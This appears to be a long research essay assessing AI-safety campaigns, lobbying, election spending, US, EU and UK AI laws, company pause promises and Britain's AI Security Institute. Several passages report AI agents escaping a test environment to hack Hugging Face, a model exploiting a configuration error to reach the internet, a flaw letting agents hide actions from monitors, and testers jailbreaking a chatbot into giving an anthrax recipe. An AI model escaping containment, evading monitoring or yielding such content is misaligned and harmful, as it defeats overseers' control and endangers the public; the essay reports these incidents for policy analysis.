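lgonza and the co-author tried to judge the campaign by comparing it with eight others in Britain, chosen for variety in their methods, size and political setting. For each they collected the number of people who signed up, the time it took, the number of staff and the advantages the campaign had at the start. They conclude that ControlAI recruited lawmakers about as fast as any of the others with fewer resources, and that giving it more money is likely to be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence.

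They also declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and whose founders and members include some ControlAI staff. ControlAI also commented on a draft. They deserve credit for disclosing this and for publishing their figures, which let readers check the conclusion.

The comparison depends on which lawmakers are counted. ControlAI's total includes peers and members of the devolved legislatures, while several of the other campaigns recruited only MPs. The table uses the study's figures for four campaigns that collected named support, and assumes that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster signatories are MPs.

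| Campaign | Aim | Months | All lawmakers per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Binding regulation of AI | 16 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature law | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask | A climate law | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

ControlAI comes second if all lawmakers are counted equally, but if only MPs are counted, it ties with Zero Hour, well behind the other two. The sixteen months used to calculate its rate start in December 2024, but García Martínez dates her first meetings to September. Over twenty months, its overall rate would fall to 6.3, below that of the People's Pledge.

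ControlAI did face a harder task in one respect. When it started, only one serving legislator anywhere in the world had signed a statement about extinction from AI, while the People's Pledge began with 61% of the public already wanting a referendum. The Big Ask, a campaign by the environmental group Friends of the Earth, had well over 100 staff and persuaded about 200,000 people to write to their MPs. But MPs who supported it only had to sign an early day motion, a kind of parliamentary petition that MPs sign readily because it has no legal effect.

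Yet the Big Ask is the campaign that led to a law. The government added a climate bill to its programme 18 months after the campaign's launch, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act two years later. Zero Hour has almost twice as many supporters in Parliament as ControlAI and asks them to back a specific bill, but that bill hasn't passed after more than five years. So the number of lawmakers who sign up is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. It probably matters more whether the government wants the law and whether voters demand it.

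Campaigners can also lose supporters at elections. The Conservative Environment Network once had more than 130 MPs, but only 49 remained after the 2024 election. ControlAI is less exposed to this risk because its signatories come from different parties and include peers, who don't have to win elections.

The study can't show how many lawmakers would have come to worry about AI anyway. García Martínez herself credits some of the campaign's growth to scandals over sexualised deepfakes and to the visible speed of AI development. ControlAI could have separated the campaign's effect from these other causes by briefing a random half of the lawmakers first and comparing what the two halves said and did in Parliament.

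Experiments on American state legislators have had mixed results. *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (Bergan, 2009) found that emails from supporters of a smoke-free workplace bill made randomly chosen legislators in New Hampshire substantially more likely to vote for it. But *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023), which reported four experiments with professional lobbyists in two states, found no effect. Neither study tested a subject as unfamiliar as superintelligence, where lawmakers have more to learn from a briefing.

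### The industry's access to ministers

AI companies were lobbying too. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry or its allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one. At the department then responsible for technology, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by almost nine to one. Google alone had 37 meetings there, while all non-industry groups together had 28.

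The industry had about three times as many meetings as ControlAI, 530 to 160, but that ratio is a poor measure of their relative access. The industry was meeting ministers, who write the government's bills, while ControlAI mostly met backbenchers and peers. A ratio of 530 to one would also be unfair, because the 530 meetings were spread across more than 50 organisations, or roughly ten each. ControlAI chose to concentrate on Parliament, and nobody has to disclose meetings with ordinary MPs, so the number of backbenchers the companies met is unknown. Ministers also see companies about data centres, jobs and government contracts, so some of the 530 meetings may have had nothing to do with safety.

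The nine-to-one ratio within a single department is more informative because it compares the same kind of meeting. The pattern in Brussels is similar. Segerie cites a count by the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that 84 of 97 senior European Commission meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry and 12 were with civil society. Officials who hear nine companies for every critic may come to treat the companies' assumptions as common sense, even if no single meeting changes a decision.

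This kind of access can also lose its value suddenly. The British government has since abolished the technology department, where most of the recorded meetings took place, and the Cabinet Office now leads on AI safety. Both the companies and the campaigners will have to build new relationships with some of the people there.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

Kokotajlo's point about the kill switch suggests that American lawmakers matter more than British ones. ControlAI has made a start in the US with little more than one full-time adviser, who briefed 18 members of Congress and the staff of more than 90 offices in about nine months. Much more money has gone into influencing who gets elected to Congress.

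Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, fought over AI in the November 2026 midterms. Public First, whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants stricter regulation. It spent more than $63 million by its own count, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it supported won, according to NDTV Profit. Leading the Future, whose donors include the investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wants light federal rules. It spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. Two of its other races, including Cindy Hyde-Smith's Senate contest in Mississippi, still had no declared winner in the days after the vote.

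Leading the Future's 85% success rate is hard to compare with Public First's 59% because Leading the Future gave money to many candidates in safe seats. Suppose, as an invented example, that a group supports 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning and eight who each have a 50% chance. It can expect 42 winners even if its money has no effect. Public First's ten wins out of 17 are also hard to interpret, because it would have expected eight or nine if every race had been a coin toss.

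Looking only at close races removes some of this distortion. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI groups lost nine of the 12 competitive races that had a declared winner by the morning after the election. Most of these groups' money came from the cryptocurrency industry, however, which spent $64 million on one Senate seat in Ohio. The AI networks had largely stayed away from close contests. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that they put $50.7 million into the primaries, and that by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

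The most expensive primary was for a Democratic congressional seat in Manhattan, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. (Sledge counted a slightly lower total of $21.3 million from federal records.) Bores lost in June even though his side had spent nearly twice as much. He might have lost by more without the $15 million, but the result was a poor return on almost a quarter of Public First's budget.

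Leading the Future also lost funding as a result of its victory. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a plan to give the group another $25 million, and the group's only named Democratic donor later said he wouldn't contribute again.

Public First had more success with two other candidates who had written state AI laws. Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado both won seats in the House, and Rutinel beat a sitting Republican, Gabe Evans, whom Public First had spent $600,000 opposing. Both will enter Congress knowing how to pass an AI law against determined opposition, which may be worth more than several votes from members with no interest in the subject.

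But conditions favoured them. Democrats won control of Congress, helped by anger about data centres, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Two-thirds of voters told exit pollsters that AI would do society more harm than good. A Democrat like Rutinel might have won that year without Public First's help. The best test would compare him with Democrats in similar districts whom neither network supported.

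### What money buys

Economists and political scientists have found better ways to isolate the effect of campaign spending. In *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending* (1994), Levitt examined House races in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. The candidates' appeal stayed much the same between races, so changes in the result were more likely to reflect changes in spending. He found that spending by either candidate had very little effect.

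Kalla and Broockman reached a similar conclusion in *The Minimal Effects of Persuasive Contact in General Elections* (2018), which combined 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on voters' choices in general elections. Persuasion works better in primaries, where voters can't choose by party. If that applies to AI, both networks were right to spend heavily on primaries, though the Bores race shows that two large sums can partly offset each other.

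Money may have more effect after an election than before it. For an earlier paper, *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* (2016), the same two researchers ran an experiment with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group described the attendees as donors, not just constituents, senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often.

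It is less clear that access changes votes. *Why Is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2003) reviewed nearly 40 studies of contributions and voting in Congress. About three-quarters of the results showed no significant effect or one in the wrong direction. Leading the Future, for example, spent more than $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, the new governor of Florida, but he then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's donors oppose.

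A small effect can still justify the cost if enough is at stake. Kang's *Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (2016) estimated that lobbying changed the chance of a policy passing very slightly, yet earned companies an average return of over 130%. Suppose a law would cost an AI company $2 billion, and $5 million of lobbying cuts the chance of its passing by half a percentage point. The company saves $10 million on average, twice what it spent. Campaigners can reason in the same way about a law that would prevent a catastrophe, but they must raise the money from donors who get no financial return.

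Companies also have an easier job because they mostly want to stop laws, not pass them. Baumgartner and colleagues followed 98 issues in Washington for *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009) and found that policy on most of them hadn't changed after four years. The side with more money didn't reliably win, but the side defending the existing policy usually did. A federal AI law has to pass the House, get 60 votes in the Senate and avoid a presidential veto, and its opponents need to block it at only one of these stages. If campaigners did get such a law passed, the same obstacles would make it hard to repeal.

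## What has direct influence changed, and has it lasted?

Because a federal AI law is so hard to pass, American campaigners have mostly won other measures, such as an executive order, state laws and promises from companies. These usually come faster than an act of Congress, but a president can revoke an executive order, and companies can drop their promises, without anyone else's approval.

### President Biden's order

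Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, eleven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT and five months after a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The order required any company training a model with more than 10^26 calculations to tell the government and share the results of its safety tests. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so it lasted less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule but hadn't finished it.

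It is hard to say how much campaigners influenced the order. Company heads, academics and advocacy groups all met White House officials that year. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, said a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI had also worried the president. ChatGPT's sudden popularity would probably have led to some kind of order even without the campaigners. But the reporting rule looks like the work of people worried about catastrophe, because someone concerned mainly with biased hiring software would have no reason to single out the largest training runs.

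A weaker version of the rule returned in June 2026, 17 months after the revocation. Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release, apparently because of their hacking abilities (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Officials met the leading companies in August to clear up confusion about the rules but kept the details private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, 2026). More than two dozen advocates asked the government to publish them, and one nonprofit sued (LaCasse, *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, 2026).

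### What California lost between SB 1047 and SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced a bill, SB 1047. Three advocacy groups sponsored it, including the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The legislature passed the bill that August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He asked a group of experts for advice. Wiener wrote a milder bill, SB 53, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto.

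Newsom's stated objection doesn't explain why he signed the second bill, SB 53. It also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue of more than $500 million. The two bills differ mainly in what they require those developers to do.

| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm | Yes | No |
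| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

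For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the largest penalty for a first violation fell from $100 million to $1 million. Losing the ban on dangerous releases probably matters more. SB 53 requires a company to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so a company can comply by following a weak plan.

Some of the lost provisions may come back. Newsom signed two more laws in 2026 that set up a system of outside assessors and auditors, though LaCasse notes that neither includes SB 1047's "kill switch".

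No large AI accident preceded either of Wiener's bills, so SB 53 is one of the clearest cases of campaigners winning a law by persuasion alone. It took effect in January 2026, 23 months after he introduced the first, SB 1047.

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act lost similar provisions before it became law. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after its sponsors agreed to drop the ban, bring the text closer to SB 53 and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. But the Act kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, about 22 months after Alex Bores introduced it.

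The European Union's AI Act has much stronger powers, but they took longer to arrive. When the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, it included no duties specific to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. The Future of Life Institute and others asked lawmakers to add them, and national governments put some in their draft in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. Advocates can therefore claim more credit for this than for Biden's order. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for these models with self-regulation, but negotiators agreed to binding rules the next month.

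The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model, order a company to reduce a serious risk and, if necessary, take a model off the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the maximum penalty under SB 53.

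Another part of the Act, its duties for "high-risk" uses of AI such as choosing whom to hire, has been delayed. These duties were to start applying on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved them to December 2027 and August 2028. Most of them concern discrimination and product safety, so the delay matters less for AI risk than it may seem. But it shows that legislators can postpone a law they have already passed if companies say they aren't ready.

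### Attempts to override the states

Congress has passed no general AI safety law, but some of its members and the Trump administration have tried to stop states from having their own. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 Trump acted without Congress. He ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, and he barred states with "onerous" ones from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal rules override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

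Neither measure is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president and the FTC lack the power to override state law. But states may weaken their laws under pressure before any court rules. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026 the governor signed a weaker replacement before a judge had decided either case, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

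The most serious attempt in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version in June. The bill Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act consist largely of disclosure and incident-reporting requirements, so the bill is aimed at the main things campaigners have won.

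*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) quotes Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah who opposes the idea, as saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The constant-chance formula used earlier for reforms gives some sense of the danger. If the median wait for the decisive choices about AI is 4 years, they have a 41% chance of coming within a three-year ban. The chance is 88% if the median is 1 year and 8% if it is 24 years.

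The November elections improved the states' position. Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. She may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes. Governors of both parties have asked Congress to let states regulate how people use AI, though they think Washington should handle national risks (PYMNTS, *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*).

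Companies' positions can shift quickly too. Anthropic said in June that states should keep full authority unless there was a strong federal law. By October it was circulating a draft bill that would override some state laws while letting the federal government block the most dangerous models, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress*. These positions may be consistent if the federal law is strong enough, but one legal expert called the draft "pretty reasonable" while considering it weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

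In early December 2026, SB 53 was still in force and the RAISE Act was still due to take effect in January. Trahan's new version would leave them in force only where they are more protective than the federal law. It would be hard to pass, because 56 senators would need four more votes to end debate, and Trump could veto it.

### Company promises and pauses

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. METR, then called ARC Evals, had developed the idea behind such policies, so the promise was a success for persuasion. It lasted 29 months, until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. SB 53 was in force by then, but it lets a company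 weaken its safety plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons for the change.

Campaigners who persuade a single company to promise a pause can expect that promise to be hardest to keep when rivals are close behind. That is also when a pause would do the most to prevent a race.

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026, both times after its own systems had misbehaved. In July its agents escaped from a test environment that was meant to be isolated and used stolen credentials and an unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face. In August OpenAI said it was slowing the development and release of new models because of concerns about security and misalignment (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*). Axios reported that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks. On 1 September OpenAI rated the hacking abilities of its new model, Astra,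 as "Critical" under its own safety framework, making Astra the first model to reach that level (OpenAI, *Path to Astra*).

The second pause came later in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, used other AI agents to look for weaknesses in its defences and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Earlier in the year, METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the patches.

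Both pauses were short, and OpenAI alone decided when they ended. They did give its staff time to fix known faults. Campaigners who want a long international slowdown would need governments to agree to something far larger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, he also promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. Employees added to the pressure for a slowdown, some by supporting an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" and others by resigning with public warnings.

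Anthropic began giving a METR team access 33 days later, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't stop it from publishing its findings, though Anthropic can require it to remove a few defined kinds of information. Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, had looked less independent because it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had argued against such commercial ties in an open letter.

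OpenAI took 65 days to name its first four evaluators. One of them, Apollo Research, will spend four months looking for signs that models secretly work against their developers' intentions. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), its six-person team has "scoped rules of access" and may publicly explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

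Relations between evaluators and staff are also tense. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who fear dismissal will tell evaluators less, and evaluators may then not know which documents to ask for.

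These promises have already produced more than many laws do in their first year. A METR team works inside a leading AI company and can publish its findings. But the companies decide whom to admit, and either could end the arrangement, as Anthropic ended its promise to pause.

### What the White House accord requires

Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" on 29 September. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of protection:

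1. Internal controls would monitor models during training and use, and stop them from gaining unintended access to other systems.
2. An internal team would check that the controls worked.
3. An outside auditor would check them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board would review the audits and make sure that managers fixed any problems.

None of this is legally binding. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) says it has no formal enforcement mechanism. None of the four layers requires a company to stop training a dangerous model, so that decision stays with the company.

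The companies met officials again on 3 December and set some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The deadlines make it easier for outsiders to notice a broken promise, but the accord sets no penalty for missing them.

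A public promise can still create legal risk through older laws. In November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds that he calls the company's safety promises deceptive and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from risky practices. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found. If Bonta wins, a company that signed the accord and ignored it might face a similar claim.

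The lawsuit also complicates Wagner's complaint that institutions are incompetent. Bonta sued four months after the attack, using general laws that aren't specific to AI, even though AI investment had helped turn California's budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). But he was responding to a break-in that had already happened, and suing afterwards would not help with a catastrophe that leaves no survivors.

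The accord might weaken the case for a law by letting politicians say they have dealt with the problem. But it can't be why bipartisan Senate talks on a safety bill failed, because they had already stalled when the companies signed (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two days after the signing, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* (Belmore, 2026) reported that a Republican objection had also blocked an AI safety bill by Senator Mark Warner.

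### Did persuasion or incidents cause these decisions?

Persuasion had the most influence on SB 1047, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties on general-purpose models, because campaigners asked for roughly these rules and no major AI accident came first. The FRONTIER Act also began before the Hugging Face attack, with a draft published in June. By contrast, OpenAI's pauses came only after its own models escaped, although people had been asking AI companies to pause since at least March 2023.

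The evaluators' access has mixed origins. By September, METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, so when Amodei offered outsiders more access, a team already knew how to use it. But his offer followed a summer of incidents and resignations. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that political pressure forced OpenAI into the agreement, while Mowshowitz says nobody forced the company. OpenAI says only that the work supports its commitments under the accord.

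Resignations are also hard to classify. LaCasse reports that, according to sources close to the Senate talks, the main motive for the talks was the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned of human extinction. An insider's warning is persuasion, but senators may have listened to Coxon because AI agents had been breaking into companies' computers that summer.

Dividing the credit between advocates and incidents may be impossible even in principle. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a government has the following chances of passing a safety law:

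- 5% with neither advocates nor an incident
- 10% with advocates alone
- 30% with an incident alone
- 60% with both

If there is an incident, advocates raise the chance from 30% to 60%. If there are advocates, an incident raises it from 10% to 60%. These increases of 30 and 50 points add up to more than the 55-point increase from having neither (5%) to having both (60%), because each makes the other more effective.

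A donor only needs to know how much the advocates add to the chance of a law. If an incident has a 40% chance of happening, they raise the overall chance of a law from 15% to 30%. Twelve of those 15 percentage points come from cases where an incident happens. Advocates in a similar position would do best to draft a bill and brief supporters before an incident, and they shouldn't conclude from a few years without one that their work is useless. They also shouldn't expect much if the first serious incident is the catastrophe they are trying to prevent.

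### Are the gains shallow and easily reversed?

The table measures lead time from a bill's introduction unless it says otherwise, and gives the position in early December 2026.

| Decision | Lead time | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | 11 months from ChatGPT's release | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| SB 1047 | None, since the governor vetoed it | Partly revived in SB 53 |
| SB 53 | 23 months from SB 1047's introduction to taking effect | In force for 11 months |
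| RAISE Act | 22 months to taking effect | Due to start in January 2027 |
| EU duties on general-purpose models | 4 years and 3 months | In force for 16 months |
| EU duties on high-risk uses | Over 6 years | Postponed until December 2027 and August 2028 |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Unclear | Dropped after 29 months |
| OpenAI's pauses | Days to weeks after an incident | Over within weeks |
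| Evaluators inside companies | 1 to 2 months from the promise | Under way |
| White House accord | 10 weeks from OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack | First deadline is 31 December 2026 |

Reformers say that gains from unreformed institutions are shallow and easy to reverse. The table supports this claim for executive orders and company promises. The laws have survived so far, though none has been in force for long and a federal override could still remove the American ones. Sponsors of the American laws had to drop the strongest provisions before governors would sign them, so it is fairer to call these laws shallow than easy to reverse.

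Reforms can also be reversed or lack binding power. North Dakota abolished Fargo's voting system, Honduras voted to abolish its special zones, and Wales's future generations commissioner can only advise. Reformers and campaigners need consent from the same officeholders, who tend to weaken whatever limits their power. A law or constitutional amendment is harder to undo than an order or a promise, whichever route produced it.

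Durability is also worth less if the decisive choices come soon. The earlier formula can take account of this. Let L be a measure's lead time and m the median wait for the decisive choices, and suppose that half of all measures of its kind have disappeared h years after taking effect. If the chance of repeal is the same every year, the probability that the measure is in force when the choices come is:

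2^(−L/m) × h / (h + m)

In a hypothetical comparison, an order takes one year to come into force and has a half-life of one year, a law takes 2 years and has a half-life of 10, and a reform takes 15 years and has a half-life of 50. If the median wait until the measure is needed is 4 years, the order has a 17% chance of being in force at that time, the law 51% and the reform 7%. If the median wait is 24 years, the chances are 4%, 28% and 44%.

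So a law with an ordinary lifespan does better than a very durable reform if AI comes soon, but not if it comes late. These lifespans are guesses, and the formula doesn't account for what each measure does. SB 53, for example, could easily be in force when a company decides whether to release a catastrophically dangerous model, but it wouldn't forbid the release.

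## Are some institutional changes narrow and quick enough?

A law against releasing dangerous AI models works only if somebody can tell which models are dangerous. Creating a public body to do this is an institutional reform, but a much smaller one than a new voting system. In his reply to Wagner, Karnofsky did not rule out changes of this size, if people first worked out which measures the new institutions were meant to support.

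### Planning as if AI were close

Karnofsky turned to nearcasting because many plans look helpful on one theory of AI and harmful on another. Helping a careful company move faster, for example, is a good idea if the main danger is a careless rival but a bad one if the main danger is haste. Nearcasting means assuming that AI will arrive soon, in a world much like today's, which settles some of these questions for the sake of argument.

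Karnofsky imagines a company called Magma, which has good reason to think it could, within about a year, build AI that can automate scientific research. Magma trains its systems by trial and error and can see little of what happens inside them. It can hold a system back for 6 to 24 months for safety without a less careful rival overtaking it. Karnofsky then asks what Magma and an imaginary international agency should do.

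Wagner would start with a better-designed government and trust it to cope with Magma, whereas a nearcaster starts with Magma itself. The company has to find out whether its new system is concealing its aims, and outsiders need to check the answer, because Magma's managers stand to make a fortune if the answer is no. The outsiders therefore need skilled testers, access to the unreleased system, and a way to get their findings to somebody who can stop the release. Each of these measures addresses a particular danger from AI. Karnofsky's objection about unpredictable effects is much weaker here, since nobody has to guess how approval voting will shape decisions about AI thirty years from now.

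Nearcasting also concentrates on the cases where preparation is most useful. If AI arrives soon, the world will still resemble today's, and people will have little time to react. Karnofsky hoped that planners could repeat the exercise and learn from how their answers changed, though he stopped short of calling this a good way to learn. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects later. One reader complained that the name borrows credibility from nowcasting, which has a track record. That seems fair, because an election soon shows whether a nowcast was accurate, while nothing similar will test a plan for Magma until it is too late to change it.

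The assumption that Magma is free to wait has probably aged worst. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and Anthropic no longer promises to pause when a rival is close behind. If a company will wait only a few weeks, there isn't enough time to set up a testing body after the dangerous system appears.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain already has something close to the body that Magma's neighbours would want. In April 2023 the government announced a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, with £100 million to spend. At first ministers also wanted it to help Britain profit from the technology. Once it was running, its emphasis moved towards safety and risk, according to someone questioning a minister at a UK parliamentary hearing. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI). It published its first test results in May 2024,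 about 13 months after the taskforce was announced.

That is very fast for institutional reform. If the median wait for the decisive choices is one year, then under the constant-chance formula a project with a 13-month lead time has a 47% chance of being ready before they are made, and a five-year reform has a 3% chance.

The AI Security Institute says it has more than 100 technical staff. It received £240 million from the government in 2025 and spends about £66 million a year, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reported that ministers promised another £120 million in October 2026.

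Other governments have copied AISI. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count similar bodies in ten other countries. These were often set up with British help, and several use AISI's free testing software. Wagner had hoped that small experiments in government would spread like this. AISI's model did so within three years, perhaps because a testing institute takes no power away from the politicians who create it.

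### What the tests found, and who acted on them

AISI's testers have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have examined, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In one session they asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. They needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

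When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to it. Six days later, AISI published its findings, rating Mythos much better at attacking computer systems than any model it had previously tested.

The companies act on some of what AISI tells them. Xander Davies, who leads one of its teams, says developers try to fix the weaknesses it finds and then report back. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic listed vulnerabilities found by AISI in the documents they published with recent models. Ministers also passed AISI's findings about Mythos to business leaders as a warning.

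These effects on decisions are real but modest. A company that patches a weakness before release was going to release the model anyway. Anthropic had already decided to keep Mythos from the public when AISI published its results. There appears to be no public case of a developer cancelling a release because AISI advised against it.

The MP Anneliese Dodds complained in the Commons that AISI's testing hadn't stopped the chatbot Grok from producing more than 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. The minister replied that many of the images were already illegal. If so, the problem was a lack of power or will to stop Grok, not a lack of information about it.

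### Testing by invitation

AISI has no legal right to see any company's model, which was a problem from the start. Rowe's *MPs on AI* describes a 2024 parliamentary report that found some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, although they had agreed to do so at a summit the previous November.

A more serious problem arose in September 2026, when the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. American officials wanted to secure their own systems first, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but Anthropic didn't share Mythos 5.1 with it.

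The British government got access back after 17 days. A company could easily release a model in that time, and AISI had needed only six days to report on the first Mythos. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reported that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked whether the new arrangement would last. He said that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

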